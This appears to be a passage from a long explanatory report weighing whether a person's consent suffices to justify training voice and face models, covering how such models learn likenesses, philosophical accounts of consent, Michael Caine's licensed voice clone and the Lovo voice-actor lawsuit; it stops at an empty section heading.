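# Is consent enough to justify training generative models on a person's face and voice?

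## How a model learns a face or a voice, and what consent does

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on many examples. Models that produce faces and voices train on recordings of real people. With enough recordings, a model can imitate an actor's voice or depict a politician at an event that never took place. Publishers use these models to narrate audiobooks, film companies use them for dubbing, and fraudsters use them to impersonate people over the phone.

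The obvious justification for training a model on recordings of a person is that the person agreed. Medicine, research and much of data protection law already rely on consent in the same way. Whether it is enough for faces and voices depends on what happens to a recording inside a model and on what consent can do.

In this report, a *likeness* is a person's recognisable face, body or voice, either as recorded or as imitated by a model. A *donor* is anyone whose recordings a developer uses for training, whether or not the developer asked or paid them. A *third party* is someone the model affects whose own recordings were not used to train it.

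### Three routes into a model

Developers usually begin with a *base model*, which they train on recordings of many people. *Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, trained on about 500,000 hours of speech in 14 languages, nearly all of it from real speakers. Its developers sorted the clips by speaker and, at each training step, took two different clips of the same person. The model receives the first clip and the words of the second, then predicts the sound of the second piece by piece. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Because the two clips contain different words, about the only useful thing the model can take from the first is how the person sounds.

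The speaker encoder turns a recording of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, the *speaker embedding*. The embedding is e = f(E(a)), where a is the recording, E is a ready-made network that describes the sound moment by moment, and f is the encoder, which pools those descriptions into one list. In Confucius4-TTS the list has 1,280 numbers. They work like coordinates on a map of voices, with similar voices close together. Training on many speakers teaches the model the whole map. The model can then produce a voice from a point on the map that belongs to nobody in the training data, as *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) explains for an older system, YourTTS.

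A finished base model consists of weights, which each donor's recordings changed slightly, and holds no separate files of donors' voices. Some evidence exists on whether a particular person can be recovered from the weights, but it concerns faces. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four image models on the names of 1,269 public figures, some very famous and some obscure. The study generated four pictures per name and used face-recognition software to compare them with a real photograph. The models often reproduced celebrities' faces, but generated a plausible invented face for names they had not learned to link to one. Resemblance rose with fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the model. For the least famous tenth, the pictures gave almost no sign of whether the name was real or invented.

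Most people in the training data may well leave no recoverable likeness behind, but the study can't quite establish this. The makers of these models do not fully disclose their training data, so some of the obscure people in the study may never have been in it. Typing a name is also only one way to request a face, and other ways might recover a likeness that a name does not.

In *fine-tuning*, a developer trains a base model further on one person's recordings. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) did this with two voice models, using one to three hours of speech per celebrity. Speech quality improved a good deal, because the rhythm and emotional range that the base model had learned from many speakers carried over to the celebrity's voice. Fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the weights, specialised in one person. That copy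 can generate a *digital replica*, which is synthetic audio or video that people would take for the real person. The actor who signs the contract supplies a few hours of recordings, and the rest of what makes the replica fluent comes from the people whose recordings trained the base model.

Some systems need no further training to copy a voice. *DS-TTS* (2025) separates methods that retrain the model on a target speaker from methods that extract features from a sample and use them to steer the model. *Zero-shot cloning* is the second kind. The user supplies a short clip and a text, an encoder computes an embedding from the clip, and the model reads the text in that voice without any change to its weights. Some systems rely mainly on the embedding, while others feed in the clip's own sounds, with or without a transcript. With a transcript, the model continues the clip as if the same person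 had kept talking. Confucius4-TTS can work from the embedding or continue from a transcript, and its later stage also takes in a spectrogram of the clip, a chart of its frequencies over time. The operator may keep or delete the clip and the embedding afterwards.

On the celebrity dataset, two older models struggled to match a voice from one clip, while newer ones did far better. NetEase Youdao has published the weights of Confucius4-TTS for anyone to download. Consent to training is therefore separate from consent to imitation, because the donors made the cloning possible but the cloned voice may belong to someone else. Image generators offer the same three routes, with photographs in place of clips.

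### What consent does

Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that valid consent cancels a duty owed to the person who gives it. This is narrower than the common claim that consent makes a wrong act right. For example, if a person has a right that others not cut her hair, her hairdresser owes her a duty not to cut it. Her valid consent cancels that duty, so the hairdresser no longer wrongs her by cutting her hair, and she no longer has standing to complain about it. Healey's account is a version of *consent as waiver*, the view that consent works by giving up a claim one would otherwise have. The view is disputed, and the Lovo lawsuit will raise some difficulties for it.

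Consent alone doesn't make an act permissible overall. Healey imagines two surgeons who freely agree to have sex when they should be in the operating theatre saving a patient. They wrong the patient, though not each other, and what they do is plainly impermissible. In another of his cases, the owner of a great painting lets someone destroy it. No individual has a right that the painting survive, but there may still be a general duty not to destroy great art.

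The question "is consent sufficient?" conflates whether the training wrongs the donor with whether it is permissible, considering everyone it affects. A donor's consent can settle whether she has a complaint, but it bears on overall permissibility only by removing that one objection, and there may be others.

Even a donor who consents may still be wronged. Healey describes a patient who agrees to either of two operations when the surgeon believes one is much better for him. If she performs the worse one, she still wrongs him, because she owes him a separate duty of care. A voice company with a signed release might likewise owe its donor reasonable efforts to protect the model from theft.

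Philosophers also disagree about what happens to the donor's interests after she consents. The legal philosopher Michelle Dempsey holds that consent permits the other party to disregard reasons based on the consenter's well-being. Healey holds instead that the right takes the place of those reasons while it stands, and that once the right is gone, they return as ordinary considerations to weigh. On his view, a studio with a valid signature should still ask whether the replica will wreck the actor's career, while Dempsey's view doesn't require it to.

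Healey's view seems better, and his counterexamples are especially relevant to voice models. Suppose someone borrows a car while the owner is on holiday, does no damage and refills the tank. The owner loses nothing, but most people think he has been wronged. Someone whose recordings were used to train a base model without her knowledge could have a similar complaint, even if the model never reproduces her voice. On the other hand, someone who buys the last cinema seats may seriously inconvenience a stranger but doesn't need the stranger's permission. Similarly, a narrator who loses work to a synthetic voice may be worse off without having had a right to veto the training. Her loss still counts in judging whether the training was permissible.

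### When consent is valid

All this assumes that the consent is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists capacity, information and voluntariness as the standard conditions, which come from medicine. The person must be able to make the decision. She must have the relevant facts, though philosophers disagree about whether she must also understand them. And she must choose freely, which rules out threats and, more controversially, some offers to people with no decent alternative.

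European law has a similar list, with additions. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. She may withdraw it at any time, and must be able to do so as easily as she gave it. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) keeps this right, along with the qualification that withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

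The GDPR also has a category of *biometric data*, which covers data that come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and can be used to uniquely identify that person or confirm their identity. Facial images are one of its examples. A speaker embedding seems likely to qualify too, especially if it comes from software built to verify speakers. If it does, a company that deletes the clip but keeps the embedding still holds the person's data.

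### The consent gap

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that this kind of consent fails for generative AI. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. They say a person can agree to the first use of her data but cannot meaningfully agree to everything a model might later produce from it. They call this difference a "consent gap" and trace it to three problems.

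**The scope problem** arises from the information condition, which says that valid consent requires a person to know what she is agreeing to. A generative model has no fixed list of outputs, so nobody who agrees to train one can meet this condition. For example, a voice actor might record for a text-to-speech system and permit its use in audiobooks. The same model could make her voice deliver hate speech, endorse a candidate or give financial advice.

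The actor permitted audiobooks, so anyone who makes her voice endorse a candidate exceeds her permission and clearly wrongs her. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, lists what determines the set of actions that someone's consent permits among the field's open questions, but this case is not a hard one. The example shows only that nobody can now enforce the limit she set. That depends on how models work and how companies distribute them, and it could change. A company can refuse a script if it keeps the fine-tuned voice on its own servers, but it mostly can't once it publishes the weights.

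Suppose instead that the actor agrees to let any buyer use the model for any script. Her consent is probably still informed, even though she can't list the scripts. No patient knows every fact about an operation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that side effects science has not yet discovered are not usually thought to invalidate a patient's consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a related view, that a person's consent can be valid even if she doesn't understand every factor that bears on her interests. The actor can easily understand the sentence "this model can say anything in your voice", and she learns more from it than she would from a long list of scripts.

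Pistilli and Trevelin could reply that a surgical patient is told the odds of each known complication, while the actor is told only what could happen, not how likely it is. Bioethicists also usually object to open-ended consent, even from patients. This seems to be what is left of the scope problem in ethics, and it too would shrink if companies kept and published decent records of misuse.

The chapter also counts the mass collection of photographs without permission as part of the scope problem, citing Clearview AI, which gathered billions of online pictures for a facial recognition tool. The plain-language version, Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* (2025), opens with a woman whose voice a system mimics under terms of service she once clicked through. These are serious wrongs, but valid consent was missing in both cases, so they don't show whether it would have been enough.

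The problem is more serious in law, because the GDPR requires *specific* consent and "training AI models" is hardly specific. Pistilli and Trevelin acknowledge that companies can sometimes process data on other grounds, such as legitimate interest. The rules may also change. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (October 2026), EU governments have agreed on a negotiating position on amendments that would, among other things, streamline AI training.

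**The temporality problem** concerns withdrawal. A donor's recordings shape the model's weights, and removing their influence generally means retraining without them. Developers also keep modifying models, often without access to the original data, which weakens the connection between the donor's agreement and the current model. Synthetic clips then spread online, where other developers may collect them as training data. On this account, a donor's consent has no natural end, unlike a patient's consent to an operation.

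How serious this is depends on the route. If an actor withdraws consent for a fine-tuned voice, the company can delete that copy of the weights. With zero-shot cloning, it can delete the clip and the embedding. In a base model, her contribution is spread through weights that thousands of other people also shaped, so removing it depends on *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. "Cannot be withdrawn" is therefore mostly a claim about present engineering, and mostly about base models. Better unlearning won't recall downloaded copies or clips already in circulation, though a photograph printed in a newspaper can't be recalled either.

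The argument also has a moral premise, that consent is defective if it can't be withdrawn. This seems true in some cases but not all. The right to leave a clinical trial may be one that nobody can sign away, but a kidney donor's consent is valid even though she can't get the kidney back. Whether the premise applies to a trained model depends on whether the model is the result of past processing, like a printed book, or a fresh use of a person's data each time it runs. For a replica, "fresh use" seems correct, since every new sentence is a new imitation of that person. For a base model that can't reproduce the person at all, the comparison with a printed book is at least defensible.

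**The autonomy trap** is the least convincing of the three. Consent is supposed to express a person's control over her own life. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that by agreeing to training, she helps build systems that may later reduce that control: recommendation systems that shape how others see her, lending models that sort her by risk, and synthetic versions of her that act against her values. Only the synthetic versions have much to do with likeness. Many valid agreements also narrow a person's later choices, such as taking out a mortgage, joining an army or selling a house.

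Consent has limits. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, points out that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. A one-year licence for audiobooks is far from that. A perpetual licence to say anything in someone's voice, which the person cannot end, is at least somewhat closer, but the problem is its terms, and the parties could write better ones.

The autonomy trap also assumes that consent matters because autonomy does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses seven rationales for informed consent, and autonomy has trouble serving as the only one. If a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding, his refusal is not autonomous in the usual sense, yet the doctors may not force him to have it. Pistilli and Trevelin partly concede this near the end, where they favour a proposal by Catherine Flick, who follows Neil Manson and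 Onora O'Neill in treating informed consent as a "waiver of normative expectations" instead of an exercise of autonomy. If consent is such a waiver, the autonomy trap gives people good reason to be careful about what they sign, but it does not make their signatures invalid. Little of this depends on engineering, but a synthetic double damages an actor's standing only as long as audiences take it for her, and reliable labels on synthetic speech would help with that.

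Pistilli and Trevelin write mainly about the people whose data are used for training. They mention others only briefly, for instance when they observe that facial recognition trained on pictures of marginalised groups exposes those communities to more surveillance. But suppose a developer closed the gap completely, so that the actor knew what the model could say, had signed for one year, and could have her voice deleted whenever she liked. She would have no complaint, but a stranger who handed over his savings after a call in her cloned voice might still have one against the developer, and she could not have waived it for him.

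## Licensed celebrity voices: the strongest case for consent

In November 2025 the British actor Michael Caine, then 92, licensed a clone of his voice to ElevenLabs, a New York company that makes voice-generation software. If consent is ever enough, it should be enough in his case, because he had sold performances for about seventy years, presumably had good lawyers, and had already retired from acting, so he wasn't signing to save his career.

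Under the licence, companies can ask to use Caine's voice for a project through the Iconic Marketplace, which ElevenLabs launched at the same time with more than 25 other famous voices. ElevenLabs also added the voice to ElevenReader, its app for listening to books, articles and PDFs.

ElevenLabs announced a deal with the American actor Matthew McConaughey on the same day, and press reports such as The Independent's *Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey partner with ElevenLabs for AI voice cloning* (2025) covered the two together. McConaughey's arrangement is simpler, since he uses the software to produce a Spanish version of his newsletter in his own voice and doesn't appear in the marketplace's catalogue. He is also a part-owner of the company. TheWrap's *Matthew McConaughey, Michael Caine Partner With ElevenLabs to Produce AI Replicas* reported that he had worked with ElevenLabs since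 2022 and invested an undisclosed sum in it.

### What outsiders know about the terms

ElevenLabs has explained how its marketplace works, mainly in *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, but has published very little about the contracts behind it.

| Term | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | For Caine, marketplace projects (films, advertising, games, audiobooks) and narration in the app. For McConaughey, his newsletter. | Any uses that Caine ruled out in advance |
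| Approval | The performer or rights holder decides on each marketplace request. | Whether Caine can refuse a text in the app |
| Pay | ElevenLabs says it pays people when it uses their voices. | The amounts |
| Duration and territory | Each marketplace contract sets its own. | The length of Caine's agreement with ElevenLabs itself |
| Ending | Nothing | Whether Caine can withdraw, and what happens to the voice model if he does or when he dies |

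The approval term is the most reassuring one, but it may not cover much. TechRadar's *How you can get (AI versions of) Judy Garland or Burt Reynolds* explained that when ElevenLabs first added dead film stars' voices to its app in 2024, users could have them read any text, as long as they didn't make recordings to share. If Caine's voice works the same way, he has approved each advertisement individually but has given blanket approval for private readings of texts he will never see.

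The launch announcement named the mathematician Alan Turing and the singer Liza Minnelli among the available voices, but the marketplace's later catalogue includes neither. Their licences may have ended, or the company may have reorganised the list.

### People who bank their voices

The case for consent is stronger still when the donor is ill. Motor neurone disease, also called ALS, often destroys a person's speech. Someone who expects this can *bank* her voice by recording sentences while she still speaks clearly. Software uses the recordings to train a synthetic voice that later reads out whatever she types. Apple has offered a version of this on its phones since 2023. Other people start late and have to rely on old recordings. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a US congresswoman with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in a voice that ElevenLabs had built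 from her past speeches.

Here the donor is also the user, and she chooses every word. The people she talks to generally know what they are hearing and why. It would be cruel to stop her, and it's hard to see what more anyone could require than her agreement, at least while she is alive and controls the device. McConaughey's newsletter is similar, though with much less at stake. Caine's licence differs from both because other people write the scripts.

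### No wrong to the willing

The argument that consent is sufficient goes roughly like this:

1. Caine has a right to decide who may copy his voice.
2. He can give up that right, wholly or partly, by consenting.
3. He validly consented, so ElevenLabs doesn't wrong him by training a model on his recordings.
4. Nobody else has a right over Caine's voice.
5. To stop the deal for Caine's own good would be paternalism, which is wrong when a competent adult understands what he is doing.
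6. So nobody has good grounds to stop the deal, and the training is permissible.

The third step is an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that no wrong is done to someone who is willing. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, its best-known modern defender, distinguished setting back a person's interests from wronging him, and argued that the criminal law should address only setbacks that are also wrongs. If someone freely agrees to a risky deal and loses by it, he is worse off, but the other party hasn't wronged him. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg compared a person's authority over his own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A nation may make foolish decisions without giving foreigners a right to invade.

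Robert Nozick took at least as permissive a view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that a person may do anything to himself, or let someone else do it, unless he has an obligation to a third party not to. Both developed an idea from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force him.

The fifth step seems right in Caine's case. Suppose a regulator blocked the licence because it thought a synthetic voice would cheapen his legacy. Caine knows more than the regulator about his legacy and how much he cares for it. He may also value things the regulator would miss, such as continuing to work at 93 without travelling to a studio. Feinberg would let the state check that Caine understood the contract and that nobody had pressured him, since this only establishes that the choice is his. Once that is established, the regulator has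 no further grounds to block the licence for Caine's own sake.

Not every limit on contracts is paternalistic, though. Seana Shiffrin argued in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that a court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract simply because it doesn't want to help one person exploit another, without assuming that it knows the weaker party's interests better than he does. This argument is important for performers who have less bargaining power than Caine, but it gives little reason to object to Caine's own deal unless the unpublished terms are grossly unfair.

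The conclusion doesn't follow, because the licence can wrong someone else even if nobody else has a right over Caine's voice. A listener, for example, has a claim that a company not use the voice to trick her. The maxim's Roman source allows for this. The jurist Ulpian considered a man who sells someone's son into slavery with the son's agreement. Ulpian says the son can't sue, because he was willing, but the father can sue in his own name, because the sale insulted him too.

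A defender of consent can reasonably reply that training a model is separate from what people do with it afterwards. Training a model on Caine's recordings deceives nobody. If someone later uses it for fraud, the fraudster commits the wrong, and fraud is already illegal. This reply works when the misuse is remote, but less well when the developer could foresee the misuse and easily prevent it, just as a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground isn't excused because someone else would have to pull the trigger.

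Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Odyssey,’ One of the World’s Oldest Stories, Gets a Modern Spin* quotes Edoardo Ballerini, an audiobook narrator who fears that publishers will license celebrity voices again and again, with "fewer possibilities for everyone else". Licensing Caine's voice doesn't seem to violate other narrators' rights, since he could have taken the same work by reading the books himself, and nobody thinks he would have needed their permission. But a human Caine can read only so many books a year, and a clone has no such limit. The total loss to other narrators could therefore be far greater, and Caine's consent does nothing to reduce it.

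### Five conditions, tried on *The Odyssey*

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a standard that keeps consent and adds to it. They call it the *minimally viable permissibility principle*, borrowing the name from start-ups that release the simplest product customers will accept. The idea is to find conditions that most people could agree on whatever their moral theory. Danaher set the principle out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), a post on his blog. It says that creating and using a digital duplicate is permissible if five things hold:

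- informed consent to its creation and continuing use
- at least some positive value
- transparency towards the people who deal with it
- appropriate mitigation of harms and risks
- no reason to think that the situation calls for the real person

They use *digital duplicate* to mean a partial copy of a real person that can do things without direct human control. Their examples include chatbots modelled on philosophers and the synthetic actors in recent *Star Wars* films. Caine's voice model is a borderline case because it reads whatever script it is given, but it is close enough to test the principle on. A banked voice under its owner's full control probably falls outside the definition.

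The best-documented use of Caine's licence is an audiobook of Homer's *Odyssey*, which ElevenLabs released free in its app on 23 June 2026. It runs for 13 hours and 19 minutes. According to TheWrap, four producers made it in six weeks, using a clone of Caine's voice as narrator, 20 other synthetic voices, and generated music and sound effects.

Danaher and Nyholm argue that consent requires more than a signature. The person must know who is copying him and why. He should be able to try out the duplicate before anyone else does, and to veto it. He can withdraw at any time, and a new kind of use needs fresh consent. ElevenLabs says it consulted Caine about the audiobook and that he approved the use of his voice and the promotional material, according to The Express Tribune's *Michael Caine’s AI-generated voice narrates new 'The Odyssey' audiobook before Nolan’s movie* (2026). The Daily Beast's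 *Oscar Winner’s AI-Generated Voice Used for ‘The Odyssey’* adds that he was paid. Caine also publicly praised the result. So he clearly agreed to this particular book, which is better than a general permission given months earlier.

Nobody outside the deal knows whether Caine could withdraw his consent. Here the principle conflicts with the argument from *volenti*. A permanent right to withdraw may protect Caine, but it also stops him from selling a binding licence, and a film studio will pay much less for a narrator who can pull out a week before the premiere. If Caine is sovereign over his voice, it seems he should be able to bind himself, as he would by signing on for an ordinary film. A compromise is to let him stop the company from generating anything new while finished works stay on sale. That would protect most of what Danaher and Nyholm care about, and publishers could probably accept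 it.

The bar for **positive value** is very low. Danaher and Nyholm think it's enough to make a duplicate of yourself because it amuses you. Other people must be able to recognise the value, so a fraudster's income doesn't count. A free recording of the *Odyssey* easily meets this condition.

**Transparency.** People should know that they are dealing with a duplicate. Otherwise the duplicate exploits trust that they would give only to the real person. Danaher and Nyholm would rather a company reminded people too often than too rarely. ElevenLabs nearly meets this standard. One page for ElevenReader's *The Odyssey* (2026) lists the narrator as "Sir Michael Caine's AI Voice", but an ElevenReader catalogue entry credits "Sir Michael Caine" and mentions the AI replica only in the description further down. Someone who reads only the credit would reasonably believe that Caine, who is 93, recorded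 all 13 hours himself in a studio. This failure is minor and easy to fix. A spoken credit at the start of the recording would help more than either page, because people often share audio files without the page they came from.

**Mitigation.** Danaher and Nyholm consider this the hardest condition to meet. It is also the vaguest, since they don't define "appropriate". They point out that someone who made a biological copy of a person could at least lock it in a room, whereas a digital copy can spread like a pirated song. By default, they put the burden on whoever has the most control over the duplicate's effects. For Caine's voice that is ElevenLabs, because licensees generate speech with its software and the company can refuse a script.

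ElevenLabs has a mixed record. According to The Independent, the company reported growing misuse of its voice-cloning tool in January 2023 and promised safeguards. A year later, a consultant used its software to imitate President Joe Biden in an automated call to thousands of New Hampshire voters. The company says it has since added measures that block the cloning of famous voices without permission.

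Michael Caine's licence probably adds little to the risk of fraud. He has made more than 160 films, so anyone who wants to clone him illicitly already has plenty of material. Giving a company a few hours of clean recordings would increase the risk more for an unknown actor.

Danaher and Nyholm's list of harms includes identity theft, bad copies that damage a reputation, lost social trust, and gaps where nobody is responsible for what a duplicate does. It doesn't include lost work for rivals such as Ballerini. They say the list is incomplete, so that harm could be added, but someone would then have to say what would mitigate it, and paying Caine more would not.

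Some occasions call for a person's real presence. Danaher and Nyholm describe a husband who sends his duplicate to chat with his wife every evening because he is busy. Even if the duplicate is a wonderful listener, the husband himself was supposed to listen. Danaher and Nyholm accept that such expectations vary, since people in some cultures show respect at a funeral by hiring mourners. An audiobook clearly doesn't require the narrator's presence. Listeners may prefer a living narrator, and many people objected online when Caine signed, but he has no obligation to read Homer to them himself.

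The *Odyssey* clearly satisfies two of the conditions and narrowly fails the transparency condition. It does reasonably well on consent and mitigation, with gaps that only ElevenLabs and Caine could fill.

### Sufficient, not necessary

Danaher and Nyholm claim that the five conditions are jointly *sufficient*, so a duplicate that meets all five is permissible. If one condition fails, the principle doesn't settle the question, and the duplicate might be permissible for some other reason. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, misread the conditions as minimum requirements and conclude that people should avoid duplication when the conditions don't hold. Danaher and Nyholm encourage this misreading somewhat by adding that a duplicate becomes less permissible the further it falls short, a claim that a sufficient condition can't support.

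It also means that the principle can't, by itself, refute the view that consent is enough. Five conditions may be sufficient together, but consent might be sufficient without the other four. We can test this by keeping consent and removing the other conditions one at a time.

An actor's valid consent isn't enough to justify everything people might do with a model of his voice, because some uses wrong other people. Suppose he lets a company phone his lonelier fans in his voice and pretend to be him. The fans can object even though he agreed. So can strangers if he lets the company publish the model and criminals use it to rob them. And if he has a voice clone call his mother every Sunday in his place, he lets her down.

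The value condition, unlike the others, is probably unnecessary. If someone makes a pointless clone of himself that harms and deceives nobody, it's hard to see what is impermissible about it, and the other conditions already rule out malicious uses.

The first and third of these examples concern how people use a model, and a company could train one innocently and never use it in either way. Only mitigation clearly bears on the training itself, because a developer should consider whether it can keep a model under control before making one. A defender of consent can therefore make a narrower claim, that an adult's informed agreement is enough to justify training a replica of him, provided the developer takes reasonable care of it. This seems true for Caine, McConaughey and people who bank their voices, at least with regard to the replica itself.

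Fenwick and Jurcys worry instead that an ethical checklist gives people nothing to enforce. They want people to have legal rights to exclude others from the data behind a digital double, to authorise uses of it and to share in the profits. Caine can afford a good contract, so he needs these rights less than almost anyone. Fenwick and Jurcys also report an objection from Miyahara and Shimizu, who argue that the principle does not account for what happens to the value of a rare talent once anyone can copy it. If Caine's voice narrates everything, it may stop being special. He can weigh for himself whatever part of that loss falls on him.

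### Licences for the dead

More than twenty of the 26 real people in the marketplace's catalogue are dead, and their estates or other rights holders approve the projects. ElevenLabs said of its first such deals, in 2024, that the heirs were excited to see the stars' legacies live on. The heirs were no doubt excited, but *volenti* requires the consent of the person copied, and Judy Garland could not have consented to voice cloning because she never heard of it. *ElevenLabs’ Latest Release Highlights the Issue of Digital Necromancy*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes the ethicist Irina Raicu, who objects to the missing consent and to how easily the technology can mislead people about what a dead celebrity said.

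Danaher and Nyholm argue that anyone who wants to duplicate a dead person should normally have got permission while that person was alive. They think anyone without permission should wait for a period modelled on copyright, which lasts roughly 70 years after death. After that, they think anyone may be duplicated. They don't give heirs the power to consent in the dead person's place, though they allow for exceptions, such as research on a public figure.

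Under a strict 70-year rule, the only people in the catalogue whom anyone could copy without prior permission would be Thomas Edison, who died in 1931, and the actress Jean Harlow, who died in 1937. That is probably too strict. Using Garland's voice to read *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* to a child at bedtime does her little harm, while using it to advertise something she despised might harm her more. But the estates' signatures mostly determine who gets the money. Living performers can avoid the problem by leaving instructions, and a licence like Caine's is an obvious place to put them.

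### The model underneath

All of this concerns copies of one person. A base model isn't a copy of anyone, and Danaher and Nyholm deliberately exclude such systems. In their terms, an AI version of Paul McCartney is a duplicate, while an AI pop star is a "novel artificial being", even if its makers trained it on thousands of real singers.

Some of the conditions apply to base models better than others. Mitigation matters more, because a base model that can clone a voice from a short clip puts everyone's voice at risk, not just the donors'. Transparency still makes sense as a rule for whoever uses the model. Almost any general-purpose voice model would meet the positive value condition, since it will always benefit someone. Real presence doesn't obviously apply to training.

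The consent requirement changes the most. Danaher and Nyholm require consent mainly because a duplicate copies part of someone's identity, and most donors to a base model are probably never copied in that sense. If a donor has no duplicate, she has nothing to try out and veto. She may still object that a company took her recordings and labour without asking, but that objection is about data and work and needs its own defence.

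Caine individually approved his part in the *Odyssey* audiobook. The 20 other voices came from ElevenLabs' library, whose performers earn money each time someone uses their voice, according to BSS's *AI name is Michael Caine* (2026). ElevenLabs said in late 2025 that the library had more than 10,000 voices and that it had paid out over $11 million in total, which works out at roughly $1,100 a voice. The company describes the library as open to its whole community, and advertises project-by-project approval only for the marketplace. The announcements about Caine don't identify the people whose speech trained the models underlying all 21 voices.

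Suppose some of those people never agreed. Caine's clone could still meet all five conditions, since the only consent they require is Caine's, and it would then be permissible under the principle. That seems like a mistake in the principle. Danaher and Nyholm could try to fix it through the mitigation condition, because the harms they list include exploiting people's work and they mention that developers already build AI by blending many individuals' attributes. But mitigation means reducing a risk, and these donors would object that nobody asked them. A simpler fix would be to add a sixth condition, that the developer did not wrong the donors to the base model.

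## The Lovo case: recordings given for research and sold as cloned voices

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sold recordings of themselves to strangers on Fiverr, a freelancing website. They later discovered that Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, selling synthetic narration by subscription, was offering what sounded like their voices. They sued in May 2024. Unlike many people whose voices are used to train models without their being asked, Lehrman and Sage had agreed to some use of their recordings, and the case depends mostly on which uses they agreed to.

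Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss on 10 July 2025. At that stage a court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the facts in Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) are allegations that no trial has tested.

### The messages on Fiverr

On 29 October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" offered Sage work. The complaint identifies him as Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders, though he didn't give his name. Sage asked what the recordings were for. He replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, which "will only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort". She asked whether anyone would broadcast them, and he repeated his answer. She delivered the recordings and Lovo paid her $400.

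In May 2020 a Lovo employee, using the name "User25199087", hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes". The employee told him the research was internal and academic. Lehrman asked for assurances that the scripts wouldn't be used for anything else or repurposed in a different order, and the employee agreed. Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) points out that Lehrman had already started recording by then. That matters little, because he hadn't handed anything over and could still have kept the files. He then delivered 104 recordings for $1,200.

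In July 2023 the two actors heard an episode of a podcast called *Deadline Strike Talk*, partly narrated by a voice that they and several colleagues took for Lehrman's. The voice was "Kyle Snow", one of those in Lovo's software, Genny. According to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* (Lehrman and Sage, 2025), Kyle Snow was the software's default voice from 2021 until September 2023. Sage found a clone of her own voice under the name "Sally Coleman". She also found an investor presentation in which Lovo had played her real recording next to the clone.

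The actors' lawyers wrote to Lovo in August 2023. Lovo replied that it had created the two "fictitious characters" from the Fiverr recordings, that its use was "fully permissioned", that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices anyway. The actors say the voices stayed available. If the complaint reports Lovo's reply accurately, both sides agreed that the clones were made from the Fiverr recordings but disputed whether the actors had permitted that use.

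### Which claims survived

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly set binding limits on use |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | Commercial use of a living person's voice requires written consent, and a clone can count as that voice |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it plausibly didn't have |
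| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo played part of the actual recording to promote its product |
| Copyright: training | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The complaint didn't explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the clones, and customers' use of them | Dismissed | Copyright protects recordings, not voices |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The actors sold their voices as a service and didn't show that they worked as brands; the alleged falsehoods were of the wrong kind |
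| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and identified no recoverable loss |
| Conversion, unjust enrichment, unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law displaces them |

The Civil Rights Law matters most here, because it protects a likeness directly. Lovo argued that the law didn't cover clones of living people, because New York's legislature had added a section in 2021 specifically on digital replicas of the dead. Oetken rejected the argument. New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could be someone's "portrait" under the law, so the legislature had no need to repeat it. He also thought Lovo's invented names for the clones made no difference, since people could still recognise the actors.

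The law has a one-year time limit, which normally runs from first publication, and Lovo had first published the voices well over a year before the actors sued. Oetken still let the claim proceed, because Genny could keep producing new clips in the actors' voices and each round of publication might restart the time limit. This supports the view that each time a replica is used to generate speech, it is a new use of the person.

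The actors' complaint is essentially that Lovo lied to them, but the court dismissed their fraud claim. Under New York law, an insincere promise to keep a contract generally counts as a breach of that contract, not as a separate fraud. Fraud damages also cover only what a person lost, not what she would have earned if the other party had been honest, and both actors had received the agreed fee.

Ethically, it matters whether Lovo ever meant to keep its word. If it did and later changed its mind, the actors' consent was valid but didn't cover the clones. If it was lying from the start, the consent was probably invalid, and Lovo wronged the actors even by using the recordings for internal research. Either way, the actors didn't permit anyone to sell their voices.

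### The claim about training

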